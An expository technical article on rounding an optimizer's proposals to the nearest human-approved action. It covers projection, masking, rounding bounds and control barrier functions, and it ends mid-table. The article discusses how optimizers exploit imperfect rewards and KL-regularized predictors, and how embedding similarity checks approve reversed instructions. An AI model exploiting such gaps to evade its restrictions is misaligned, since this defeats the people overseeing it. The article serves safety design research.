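# Rounding an Optimizer's Proposals to the Nearest Approved Human Action

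## What it means to round a proposal to an approved action

Rounding to an approved action is a way of restricting a computer program that makes decisions. One part of the program, the optimizer, searches freely for the action that scores best on some measure and proposes it. A second part finds the closest action in a library, a finite list of actions that people have performed before and approved. The program then carries out the library action instead of the proposed one. This is meant to keep most of the benefit of the search while excluding actions that nobody has examined.

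People want such a restriction because a score rarely captures everything its designers care about. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, give the example of a simulated car rewarded for reaching its destination safely. The car could earn that reward while driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. A library of approved manoeuvres from human drivers would probably exclude such driving.

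### A small case: "open TV"

VirtualHome, a household simulator, lets a virtual character perform 42 basic actions, such as walking to something or opening it. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models to plan chores for such a character and found that the models worded some steps in ways the simulator could not execute. For example, a model may write "open TV" instead of "switch on TV".

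Their program turns the model's phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. It has already done the same for all 47,522 steps the simulator accepts, counting each combination of action and object separately. It then picks the step whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the phrase, which means that the two lists, treated as arrows, point in the most similar directions. The ranking also gives some weight to the probability the model assigned to its own phrase. The program adds the chosen step to the plan and to the text from which the model writes the next step.

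Vetting is missing here, because nobody examined the 47,522 steps one by one and approved each for stated situations by a stated test. They are the steps the simulator can run.

### The formula

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the usual letters for the reinforcement learning terms used here. The state *s* is the situation the system is in, for instance which room the character stands in and whether the television is on. An action *a* is what the system does next, and the reward *r* is a number that scores the result. A policy π is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities for several actions. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. The optimizer in a rounding scheme is often such a policy, but it can also be a planner or a language model.

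Write *p* for the proposal and *L(s)* for the library entries approved for state *s*. The executed action is then

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a \in L(s)} \operatorname{dist}(p, a),$$

that is, the entry at the smallest distance from the proposal. Replacing a proposal with the closest permitted action is a projection. When the permitted set is finite, it is also rounding, in the same sense in which 3.7 rounds to 4.

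Most work on projection concerns continuous permitted sets. A finite library works differently because it alters every proposal that is not already on the list, including harmless ones. Suppose a car may drive at any speed up to 50 km/h. Projection changes a proposal of 70 to 50 and leaves a proposal of 44 alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) defines projection this way, so that it alters only unsafe proposals. If a library of three speeds, 0, 30 and 50, replaces the range, the proposal of 44 becomes 50 even though 44 is within the limit.

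Rounding can also turn a tiny difference into a large one. If 30 and 50 are neighboring approved values, 39 rounds to 30 and 41 rounds to 50. At exactly 40, the formula gives no single answer without a rule for breaking ties. Markgraf and colleagues avoid ties by assuming that the permitted set is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted, but a list with more than one entry never meets that condition.

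### Projection, replacement and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods for restricting a learning agent to safe actions into three classes. All three rely on a safety function φ(*s*, *a*), which equals 1 when a check has verified that action *a* is safe in state *s*. An action passes only if every state it might lead to is safe and has at least one verified action available, so the check covers more than the next moment.

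In action replacement, a proposal that fails the check gives way to a substitute that need not resemble it. For the car that proposes 70, a fixed failsafe controller might brake to a stop, or the system might draw a speed at random from the verified range. Action projection picks the verified action closest to the proposal, here 50. Action masking steps in earlier, so that the agent can choose only among verified actions and never outputs 70 at all. For a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest:

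$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' :\, \varphi(s,a')=1} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Other work uses the term "projection" more loosely. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) uses "policy projection" for a design that assigns unsafe actions zero probability before the agent acts. Krasowski and colleagues would call this masking.

Unlike replacement, projection preserves some of the proposal's purpose. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes how a robot that switches to the safest available action whenever a proposal fails ignores the task and moves jerkily. The weakness of projection is that it also keeps the executed action as close to a dangerous proposal as the permitted set allows. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projecting onto the edge of the safe set often left few safe actions at the next step, and replacement performed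 better in their benchmark.

For a finite library, masking is the harder alternative to dismiss. If the optimizer can score the entries, it could take the one with the highest score. Rounding instead takes the entry nearest to the best unrestricted action, which may not be the best entry in the library. Rounding makes most sense where scoring every entry is impractical, or where the optimizer produces free text and its designers cannot or would rather not change it.

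### Four choices for the designer

The formula doesn't specify who approves the entries, or for which situations. Switching on the stove is fine with a pot of water on it but not with a tea towel on it, so approval has to apply to a pair of state and action, as φ(*s*, *a*) does. A calculation can do the approving instead of a person. The robot filter in *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) has a library of primitive motor commands, and a simulation scores each one at every step. The score *V* is the worst safety margin over the next few moments, given the best driving the program can find. The filter keeps a command only if its score is at least (1 − γ) times the current one, where γ sets how fast the robot may use up its margin. It then rounds the planner's command to the closest one remaining and executes that. *LAGO* (2026), a system in which language-model agents build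 a library of reusable helper agents, tests each new helper before admitting it. It also records the helper's prompt, tools and model version, which is sensible because approval of one version is weak evidence about the next.

The choice of distance is the one most likely to go wrong without anyone noticing. Ordinary straight-line distance may be enough for motor commands, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to define a suitable distance for actions that form a list of unlike things. Text embeddings can measure the similarity of any two sentences, but the result depends heavily on wording and topic. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer, and the ninth had a tie. That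 example is worse than average. Over a larger set of sentences with very close paraphrases, the models placed the paraphrase closer in about 77% of cases, and the negation was at least as close in the rest.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found the same weakness in a deployed check meant to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.96, while the alarm was set to sound below 0.60. The check missed all 56 harmful rewrites that Frias tried. This was a small study by one author, and its best embedding models did much better when the paraphrase and the reversal shared equally many words with the original. Still, if a library of approved actions contains "administer the drug" but has no entry for withholding it, a proposal to withhold the drug may be rounded to administering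 it.

The formula always returns an approved action, even when none is close to the proposal, so designers usually add a cut-off. Huang and colleagues end the plan when the best match scores too low. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026), a test environment where agents propose research steps in free text, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a hint. By the fourth hint, the environment gives the intended step outright. *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated 3D spaces, prompts the agent once more for a valid action and counts the step as lost if it still gets none.

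Standing still is harmless in a benchmark but can be dangerous on a motorway, so control engineers keep a fallback ready. Feng and colleagues use the safest trajectory their simulation has found, and Krasowski and colleagues describe continuing with the last plan that passed the check. The system can also ask a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks actions on one list, allows those on another and sends the rest to a human, with the known drawback that people who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. *LAGO* instead lets the agent use its ordinary tools freely when no entry fits. That is reasonable for a library meant for reuse, but in a safety scheme it would lift the restriction in exactly the situations that nobody had vetted.

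The last choice is whether to train the optimizer with the projection in place. A designer can add the projection only after training, or include it during training in one of two ways that Markgraf and colleagues distinguish. The first treats the projection as part of the environment. The learning algorithm stays the same, and its critic, a learned estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state, has to learn the projection's effect from experience. The second treats the projection as part of the policy, and the training signal passes back through it. Both suffer from action aliasing. Proposals of 70 and 170 km/h both become 50 and earn the same reward, so the optimizer gets no signal that 170 was the worse proposal. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposal and the executed action.

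Training an optimizer with the projection in place also changes what its proposals represent. Once the optimizer has learned which outputs round to which library entries, its proposals become an indirect way of selecting entries and no longer show what it would do without restrictions.

### Hard projection and the soft pull

Under a hard projection an unlisted action never happens. Many systems use something gentler, a pull towards human behaviour that makes unusual actions costly without forbidding them. Cornelisse and colleagues first train an imitator τ on recorded human driving. They then train the driving policy π among copies of itself, and add to the quantity that training minimizes the term

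$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) \right],$$

where the KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and λ sets the strength of the pull. Thirty minutes of human driving were enough to cut the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed human traffic from 2.1% to 0.7%. An earlier version of the idea, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), applied the pull while a game-playing program was searching for its move.

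How much such a pull forbids depends on the order of the two distributions in the divergence. Suppose the policy copies the imitator 90% of the time and spends the other 10% on a manoeuvre to which the imitator gives zero probability. The term above is then −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If the two distributions are swapped, the divergence is infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the swapped form and describes it as the usual safeguard when developers train language models by reinforcement learning.

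They argue that even this stricter form can fail. Developers have only a model that predicts the human policy, not the policy itself. In a situation unlike any in its data, a good predictor must assign some probability to actions the humans would never take, and the optimizer can exploit that. They prove, for an idealized predictor, that after any unprecedented event some policy achieves a nearly maximal score while diverging only slightly from the predictor, provided the event and the score are simple to describe. The bound does not depend on how safely the humans behaved. In a test on a real language model, the effect was visible but far from catastrophic.

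A library closes that gap because a novel situation does not add entries to it. But it records only which actions people approved, not how often they take them. Quantilizers do use that frequency, because they sample from the better-scoring part of what people would do. *VAM* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, uses a soft version of the restriction, penalizing the model for any move outside a permitted set. As the penalty grows without bound, the best policy stops making such moves, just as it would under a hard restriction.

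### Performance lost, danger removed

Replacing a proposal with the nearest approved action can reduce both performance and danger, but one reduction can be large while the other is small. A library whose only entry is "do nothing" removes whatever danger lies in acting, along with all the usefulness, while a library of everything people have ever done preserves most of the performance but removes little of the danger.

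The household case partly answers the first question. For one of the models Huang and colleagues tested, the share of plans the simulator could run rose from 18% to 79% with the matching procedure and a better choice of example in the prompt, while the share human judges considered correct fell from 65% to 55%. Part of the loss came from proposals such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which combine several steps and have no good single match. The experiment doesn't show whether the plans were safe, since a step the simulator can run may still be dangerous.

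The idea appears to have no founding paper, and its parts come from separate fields. Mathematicians who study rounding have worked out how much a solution can lose when it is moved to a permitted point. Control engineers project commands onto sets of safe actions, mostly continuous ones, and reinforcement learning researchers have studied how this affects training. Experiments with finite libraries mostly test whether an agent completes its task. Feng and colleagues come closer than most to the full idea, combining a library, a distance and a safety check in a single robot, but their library contains motor commands that no person approved one by one. Few studies pair a strong optimizer with a library that people have vetted and measure both performance and harm.

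## Rounding theory: how much performance is lost

Mathematicians took up rounding to solve planning problems, not to improve safety. Many of these problems need whole-number answers, since a firm cannot open half a warehouse, and finding the best one can take an impractical amount of computing. Dropping the whole-number requirement gives an easier problem, called a relaxation, which a computer can usually solve quickly if the score and the limits are linear. Rounding then turns the fractional solution into a permitted whole-number one. This is like replacing a proposal with an entry from an action library, where the entries are the permitted whole-number answers.

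The relaxation allows every permitted answer and many others, so its best score is at least as good as the best permitted score. The integrality gap is the ratio between these two scores. For a class of problems, mathematicians quote the worst ratio for any problem in the class. The gap measures how much performance is lost when someone picks the best permitted answer. Picking the permitted answer nearest to the relaxation's best answer can lose much more.

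### The nearest answer and the best answer

Consider a problem with two whole numbers to choose, *x* and *y*, neither of them negative:

$$\text{maximize } x + 0.64y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 50x + 31y \le 250, \quad 3x - 2y \ge -4.$$

Peking University's *Introduction to Integer Programming*, a set of lecture slides, uses the same problem with the score multiplied by 50. If fractions are allowed, the best point lies where both limits bind. The second limit gives *y* = (3*x* + 4)/2, and substituting this into the first gives 193*x* = 376. So *x* is 376/193, about 1.95, and *y* is 950/193, about 4.92. Without the factor of 50, the score is about 5.10.

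Rounding each number separately gives (2, 5), which breaks the first limit because 100 + 155 is 255. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, rounded solutions in general may not satisfy the limits and may not be near the best solution. Only 19 whole-number points satisfy both limits here. The table shows the four with the highest scores, along with (2, 5).

| Point | Distance from the proposal | Score | Permitted? |
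|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 0.09 | 5.20 | no |
| (2, 4) | 0.92 | 4.56 | yes |
| (3, 3) | 2.19 | 4.92 | yes |
| (4, 1) | 4.43 | 4.64 | yes |
| (5, 0) | 5.79 | 5.00 | yes |

Of the 19 permitted points, (2, 4) is closest to the proposal, but three others perform better. The best, (5, 0), is farthest from the proposal.

This happens because the direction of a move matters more here than its length. The proposal and (5, 0) both lie on the boundary of the first limit, and the score hardly changes along that boundary because the ratio of 50 to 31 is almost the same as that of 1 to 0.64. Moving 5.79 units along the boundary lowers the score by only 0.10, while moving straight down towards (2, 4) lowers it by 0.64 per unit.

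Of the total rounding loss of 0.54, the restriction to whole numbers therefore accounts for 0.10 (an integrality gap of 1.02), and the rule of taking the nearest point accounts for the other 0.44. Most of the loss came from how the system chose among the library's entries, but a designer who saw only the total might blame the library and add more.

Integrality gaps can also be very large. Suppose a host wants to invite as many of 100 people as possible without inviting any two who dislike each other, and they all dislike each other. The host can invite only one person. The relaxation allows fractional invitations and requires only that the fractions for any two people add up to at most 1, so its best solution is half an invitation for everyone, for a total of 50. Choosing the nearest guest list doesn't help to round this solution, because every possible list, including the empty one, is equally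 far from it.

### Rounding methods that carry a guarantee

Some rounding methods guarantee a limit on the loss, and the simplest is close to ordinary rounding. Suppose a museum wants to spend as little as possible on guards, who stand at corridor junctions, while keeping a guard at one or both ends of every corridor. The relaxation gives each junction a fraction of a guard, and the two fractions for any corridor must add up to at least 1. Peking University describes a method that rounds every fraction of 0.5 or more up to 1 and the rest down to 0. Two fractions that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 0.5, so every corridor keeps a guard. No fraction more than doubles, so the total wage is at most twice the lowest possible.

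This is rounding to the nearest whole number, but the proof depends on each corridor having exactly two ends. If three posts overlook a room and the relaxation assigns a third of a guard to each, the same rule rounds all three down to zero and leaves the room unwatched.

Randomized rounding, which Prabhakar Raghavan and Clark Thompson introduced in 1987, can deal with such cases. It treats each fraction as a probability. With three posts at one third each, the chance that the room gets no guard is (2/3)³, or about 30%. More generally, if the fractions *x*ⱼ for a room add up to at least 1, then

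$$\Pr(\text{room unwatched}) = \prod_j (1 - x_j) \le e^{-\sum_j x_j} \le \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37.$$

The expected cost of one draw equals the cost of the relaxed solution. If the museum makes ten independent draws and staffs every post selected at least once, the chance that a particular room is unwatched is at most *e*⁻¹⁰. For a museum with 1,000 rooms, the chance that at least one room is unwatched is then below 5%, and the expected cost is at most ten times that of the relaxed solution. The argument depends on wages adding up and on one guard being enough for a room.

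Something similar is possible with actions. A randomized rule could round a proposed 44 km/h to 50 with probability 0.7 and to 30 with probability 0.3, which averages 44, instead of always rounding it to 50. This would lose nothing on average if value were linear in speed, but value rarely is. For example, a car that switches between 30 and 50 in traffic flowing at 44 does worse than one that stays at 44.

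The best-known guarantee concerns maximum cut, the problem of dividing a group of people between two rooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Each person *i* gets a number *x*ᵢ, which is +1 for one room and −1 for the other. A quarrelling pair contributes (1 − *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ)/2, which is 1 if the two are apart and 0 if they are together. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes, explains the method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in 1995. They replaced each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space. A pair whose arrows form an angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2, and a computer can efficiently find the best arrangement of arrows.

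To get back to two rooms, the method cuts the space with a random plane through the origin and puts everyone whose arrow lies on the same side into the same room. The plane separates two arrows with probability θ/π. The guarantee then follows from one inequality:

$$\frac{\theta}{\pi} \ge 0.878 \cdot \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2} \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } \pi.$$

The worst angle is about 134 degrees, where the relaxation counts the pair as 0.845 and the random plane separates it with probability 0.742. Across all pairs, the method therefore separates on average at least 0.878 times the relaxation's total, and so at least 0.878 times the largest number possible. By comparison, *Classifying Approximation Algorithms* (2021) gives a guarantee of 0.5 for assigning people to rooms by coin toss.

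Three people who all quarrel with one another make a small test case. The best relaxed score is 2.25, with their arrows 120 degrees apart. Almost any plane leaves one arrow on one side and two on the other. This separates two of the three pairs, the most any split can separate. Assigning sides by coin toss separates 1.5 pairs on average.

Rounding with a random plane is also nearest-point rounding in a sense, since it amounts to choosing two opposite poles and sending each arrow to the closer one. But the guarantee depends on choosing the poles at random and on the match between angles and scores, so it doesn't hold for fixed poles. For example, if four people all quarrel with each other, their arrows can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and badly placed poles then divide them three against one. That separates three pairs, while an even split would separate four.

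*Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) describes a limit that Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman proved for the Max-Cut problem. No rounding rule that uses only the vectors, and ignores which vertices share an edge, can guarantee a better result than random hyperplane rounding. Rounding to the nearest approved action is similar in that it uses the proposal's position and ignores how the approved actions score.

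Until October 2026, nobody knew whether an efficient method could beat 0.878. That August, *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) reported that mathematicians had shown that beating 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. They could lower the figure to 0.878 only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI then released proofs by an internal model that settled the question. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof of the conjecture and a separate, direct proof that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio by any fixed amount is NP-hard. Another proof in the same group shows that no efficient method can improve on the factor of two for the museum guards by any fixed amount, again unless P = NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture also implies that for many other optimization problems,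 doing even slightly better than this kind of relaxation is NP-hard.

These results concern permitted sets far too large to list. A human-vetted library is usually short enough for a computer to go through every entry, so its designer must instead worry about whether the entries' scores can be trusted.

At the other extreme, rounding loses nothing in some problems. When a firm assigns workers to jobs, with at most one job per worker and one worker per job, every corner of the relaxed region is already a whole-number answer, as Peking University shows. A linear score always reaches its maximum at some corner. The designer of an action library could use the same idea. If the score is linear, a library containing the corners of the region of possible proposals loses nothing, however few entries it has in the middle.

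### How far away the best answer can be

Proximity theorems limit how far the best permitted answer can lie from the relaxed one. William Cook and three colleagues proved a classic version in 1986. As Eisenbrand and Weismantel (2017), in *Proximity results and faster algorithms for Integer Programming using the Steinitz Lemma*, restate it, for every relaxed optimum *x*\* of a problem with *n* variables there is a whole-number optimum *z*\* such that

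$$\|x^* - z^*\|_\infty \le n\,\delta.$$

The left side is the largest difference in any one variable. On the right, δ is the largest absolute determinant of any square block of the table of coefficients in the limits. For the problem with 19 permitted points, *n* is 2 and δ is 50 × 2 + 31 × 3 = 193, so the theorem allows a difference of up to 386, while the actual difference is 4.92. The bound is correct but useless for such a small problem, where every permitted point is less than 6 units away.

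Eisenbrand and Weismantel removed the dependence on the number of variables. For a problem with *m* equations whose coefficients are at most Δ in size, they proved that some whole-number optimum satisfies

$$\|x^* - z^*\|_1 \le m\,(2m\Delta + 1)^m,$$

where the left side now adds up the differences in all the variables.

Their proof takes the whole-number optimum closest to the relaxed one and treats the difference between them as a walk. Each step adds or removes one unit of one variable, and at most *m* extra steps account for the leftover fractions. Using Steinitz's 1913 lemma, they reorder the steps so that the running totals in the *m* equations stay within *m*Δ of zero. Only (2*m*Δ + 1)ᵐ combinations of whole-number totals fit in that range. If the walk were longer than *m* times this number, it would return to some combination so often that it would contain a loop made only of whole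 units. Removing that loop would give an equally good whole-number solution closer to the relaxed one, which contradicts the choice of the closest optimum.

The bound improves to 2Δ when there is only one equation. If someone fills a container to an exact weight with items of up to 10 kg each, the relaxed packing and some best packing of whole items differ by at most 20 items in total, whether there are 50 kinds of item or 50,000. The classic bound, converted to the same measure, would allow a difference of 25,000 items with 50 kinds and 25 billion with 50,000. *Integer programs with nearly totally unimodular matrices* (2024) extends the approach to problems such as assigning workers to jobs with a few additional equations, where the limit on the distance also does not depend on the number of variables.

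A proximity theorem limits the area a solver has to search, but it doesn't justify taking the nearest permitted point. The solver still has to compare scores within that area, as Eisenbrand and Weismantel do with their own bound. In *Breaking the Grid*, Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues (2026) do something similar in reinforcement learning, for sets of up to 10³⁶ actions. Their program samples permitted actions near the proposal, sometimes as few as 40, and a critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. They describe simple rounding as efficient but suboptimal in complex problems.

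These theorems also don't carry over to a library of approved actions. The proof relies on whole-number points remaining whole when whole-number steps are added or subtracted. Approved actions don't combine like that, since a person may have approved braking hard and turning sharply separately but not together. Without this property, the best entry in an arbitrary library can be anywhere.

### A bound for action libraries

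A weaker guarantee does hold for any library, and it needs only two numbers. One is *L*, the most that the value of an action can change per unit of distance. The other is the covering radius *r*, the largest distance from any possible proposal to its nearest entry. If the proposal *p* is the best of all possible actions and *a* is the entry nearest to it, then

$$V(a) \ge V(p) - L \cdot \operatorname{dist}(p, a) \ge V(p) - Lr.$$

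So rounding loses at most *Lr*. No entry can be worth more than the unrestricted best, so the value of *a* is also within *Lr* of the value of the best entry in the library. In the whole-number problem, the score changes by at most 1.19 per unit of distance, and the nearest permitted point is 0.92 away. The bound is therefore 1.10, about twice the actual loss of 0.54.

An agent that acts repeatedly can lose something at every step. Let *g* be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which each later step counts for less. Write *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting optimally without restriction. *V*(*s*) is the highest value of *Q* in that state, and *W*(*s*) is what the agent earns if it rounds at every step, this one included. If *Q* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then

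$$V(s) - W(s) = \big[V(s) - Q(s,a)\big] + \big[Q(s,a) - W(s)\big] \le Lr + g\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') - W(s')\big],$$

where *s*′ is the next state. The first bracket is the loss from rounding once, and the second is the loss from rounding at all later steps. Let *D* be the largest possible difference between *V* and *W* in any state. Then *D* ≤ *Lr* + *gD*, and so

$$D \le \frac{Lr}{1 - g}.$$

With *g* = 0.99, the loss over a whole run can reach 100 times the loss from a single step, but rewards add up in the same way. If *Lr* is 0.02 and an unrestricted agent earns 1 per step, the agent that rounds loses at most 2 out of 100. The bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because an agent can lose the full amount if its best action is always *r* away from the nearest entry and its choices don't affect later states.

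### The size of the library

A small covering radius requires a large library, and the number of entries grows very quickly with the number of things an action controls. Suppose an action consists of *d* settings, each between 0 and 1, and the distance between two actions is the largest difference in any one setting. Each entry then covers a box with sides of length 2*r* and volume (2*r*)ᵈ. The boxes have to fill a space of volume 1, so the library needs at least

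$$N \ge \left(\frac{1}{2r}\right)^d$$

entries. An evenly spaced grid achieves this number whenever 1/(2*r*) is a whole number.

| Covering radius | 2 settings | 6 settings | 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 15,625 | about 9.8 million |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 0.025 | 400 | 64 million | about 10 trillion |

Vetting a million entries at one minute each would take a person about eight years of full-time work, even if each entry needed approval for only one situation. With two settings, 10,000 entries could achieve a covering radius of 0.005, but with ten settings the radius would be at least 0.199. Some proposals would then differ from every entry by about a fifth of the full range in at least one setting.

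A library needs even more entries when each entry is a whole plan, because every moment of the plan adds settings. A plan that fixes speed and steering at eight moments has 16 settings, and a covering radius of 0.05 would take 10¹⁶ entries. Some libraries can manage with far fewer, because the bound only requires entries near the proposals that the optimizer actually makes. This helps driving planners that choose among recorded human manoeuvres, since no sensible driver would attempt most combinations of speed and steering.

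### When the bound fails

The bound's usefulness depends on how distance is measured. Hoppe and colleagues distinguish actions with a natural order and even spacing, such as prices, from unordered ones, such as catalogue items, where items with neighboring numbers may have nothing in common. They prove that their method improves the estimated value for ordered actions, but for unordered ones they have only good experimental results. Distances between text embeddings can be just as unhelpful. The opposite drug instructions that Frias compared are only 0.04 apart, if distance is 1 minus similarity. If the choice between them decides the whole outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, then *L* is at least 25. For any covering radius above 0.04, the bound is then greater than 1, the largest possible loss, so it provides no information.

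Value can also change abruptly even when the distance measure is sensible. Optimizers tend to choose solutions at the limits, and the relaxed solution was at the corner where both limits bind. The whole-number point closest to that corner, (2, 5), was only 0.09 away but broke a limit. Similarly, if a car plans to pass a parked van with 20 cm to spare and the nearest approved path is 30 cm closer to the van, rounding to that path would make the car hit the van. Vetting each action for the situation it is used in should exclude that path, but the nearest remaining approved path may be much farther away.

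In a long run, *L* has to include the delayed effects of an action as well as its immediate reward. Suppose a small difference between two situations grows by a factor *k* at every step. Its effect on the reward *t* steps later is then proportional to (*gk*)ᵗ, and these effects have a finite sum only if *gk* is below 1. With *g* = 0.99, growth of 2% per step makes the sum infinite. *L* can still be finite if later actions correct the drift, but the designer would have to show that they do.

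The derivation also assumed that the proposal was the best possible action. A trained optimizer has only estimates. If its estimate of *Q* can be wrong by up to ε, its proposal can fall short of the best action by 2ε, because it may overrate the action it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. The limit on the loss over a run becomes

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + Lr}{1 - g}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and *g* = 0.99, errors in the estimate alone can reduce performance by 10, and enlarging the library does not reduce that loss. These errors may be larger for proposals than for entries. Hoppe and colleagues point out that a critic trained only on permitted actions gives inaccurate values for the points between them, where an unrestricted optimizer searches. Scoring the entries directly, where practical, avoids relying on those values.

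The most serious case is an optimizer that finds the best action by its own score when that score leaves out something people care about. Let *H* be the harm an action does, from 0 to 1, and assume it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If every approved entry has a harm of at most 0.05 and the covering radius is 0.1, no proposal can have a harm above 0.15, so rounding to the library can prevent little harm. If a proposal has a harm of 0.9, it must be at least 0.85 away from every entry, so the covering radius is at least 0.85 and the performance guarantee is very weak.

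A library can therefore combine a strong performance guarantee with a large reduction in danger only if harm changes much faster than performance over the same distance. Overtaking a cyclist may be an example, since passing at a meter and a half instead of half a meter hardly lengthens the journey but greatly reduces the risk.

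## Safe-set theory: when the projected action is guaranteed safe

Whether an action is dangerous depends on the situation. Driving at 30 km/h is fine on an empty street but could be fatal in front of a closed level crossing. A person who approves "drive at 30 km/h" approves it for the situations they have in mind, so the approval is of little use unless something checks that the current situation is one of them.

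Control engineers can make this check for machines whose motion they can model, and in some cases they can prove that correcting a system's proposals will keep it safe at every later step. Most of these proofs concern continuous commands, such as speeds, but much of the reasoning also applies to a library of approved actions.

### Why a safe action must leave another one available

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define safe actions using a set of safe states, which meet every safety requirement. An action is in the safe action set if every state it might lead to is safe. They also require that each safe state can be followed by a sequence of safe actions, because a state can meet every requirement now and still make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car 20 cm from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit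 anything yet, but the driver can't prevent the crash.

Krasowski and colleagues build this requirement into their safety function φ(*s*, *a*). Their Proposition 1, that a system which starts in a verified state can stay safe throughout its run, follows by induction. If the system starts in a state with at least one verified action and takes one, the next state is safe and also has a verified action, so the same argument applies at every later step.

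In this proof, safety comes entirely from the set of verified actions. The system would be equally safe whether it took the verified action closest to the proposal, the one with the highest score, or one chosen at random. Choosing the closest only helps performance. The check may reject some safe actions, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one.

In a run of fixed length, the last state needs no verified action, so a car could pass the check while heading for a wall at full speed if the run ended just before the crash. A system that keeps running needs an invariant set, which is a set of states it can stay in forever with the right choice of actions.

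One way to find an invariant set is to start with all the states that meet the requirements, then remove every state in which no available action is guaranteed to keep the system in the set. Removing these states can leave others without a safe action, so the process repeats until there are no more states to remove. For a car approaching a wall, the first round removes the states in which it will crash within one step whatever it does. Later rounds remove states farther from the wall, until only those with enough room to stop or turn away remain.

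*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computes such a set for a simulated car on a race track. The faster the car moves, the farther it must be from the edge of the track to count as safe.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets us check an action without working out every possible future. It assigns each state a safety margin *h*, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. If *h* is smooth, a system stays inside the set exactly when *h* is not falling anywhere on the edge, where *h* is zero.

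Some earlier methods required that *h* never fall anywhere in the set. Under that rule a vehicle could never move closer to a wall, however far away it was. The modern condition lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h, \qquad k > 0.$$

Ames and colleagues allow other increasing functions of *h* on the right-hand side, but the proof is shortest for this one. Multiplying by $e^{kt}$ gives

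$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{kt}h\right) = e^{kt}\left(\frac{dh}{dt} + kh\right) \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-kt}.$$

A margin that starts above zero therefore never reaches zero. The filter executes the action *u* that is closest to the proposal *p* and meets the condition:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - p\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(s, u') \ge -k\,h(s).$$

Suppose for now that a vehicle can change speed instantly. It is 5 m from a wall and must stay at least 1 m away, so its margin is *h* = 5 − 1 = 4. Driving toward the wall at speed *v* reduces the margin at the same rate, so *dh*/*dt* = −*v*. With *k* = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −*v* ≥ −0.5 × 4, or *v* ≤ 2. If the optimizer proposes 6 m/s, the filter executes 2 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s when the vehicle is 3 m from the wall and to 0.5 m/s at 2 m.

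The filter changes only the part of a proposal that uses up the margin too fast. If the optimizer proposes 6 m/s toward the wall and 3 m/s along it, the vehicle moves at 2 m/s toward the wall and still at 3 m/s along it. In many mechanical systems the action has a linear effect on the margin, so that *dh*/*dt* = *c* + *b*·*u*, where *c* and *b* depend only on the state. For such systems, Wang and colleagues give a direct formula, provided the action has no limits of its own:

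$$u = p + \frac{\max(0,\; -kh - c - b\cdot p)}{\|b\|^2}\; b.$$

For the vehicle driving straight at the wall, *c* is 0 and *b* is −1. The proposal misses the condition by 4, so the formula gives 6 − 4 = 2. The calculation takes almost no computing time, so a filter can repeat it many times a second. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the technique's use on an F-16 jet.

### A library of four speeds

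Now suppose the vehicle may only use four approved speeds: 0, 1, 3 and 6 m/s.

| Entry | Difference from the proposal | Position after one second | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
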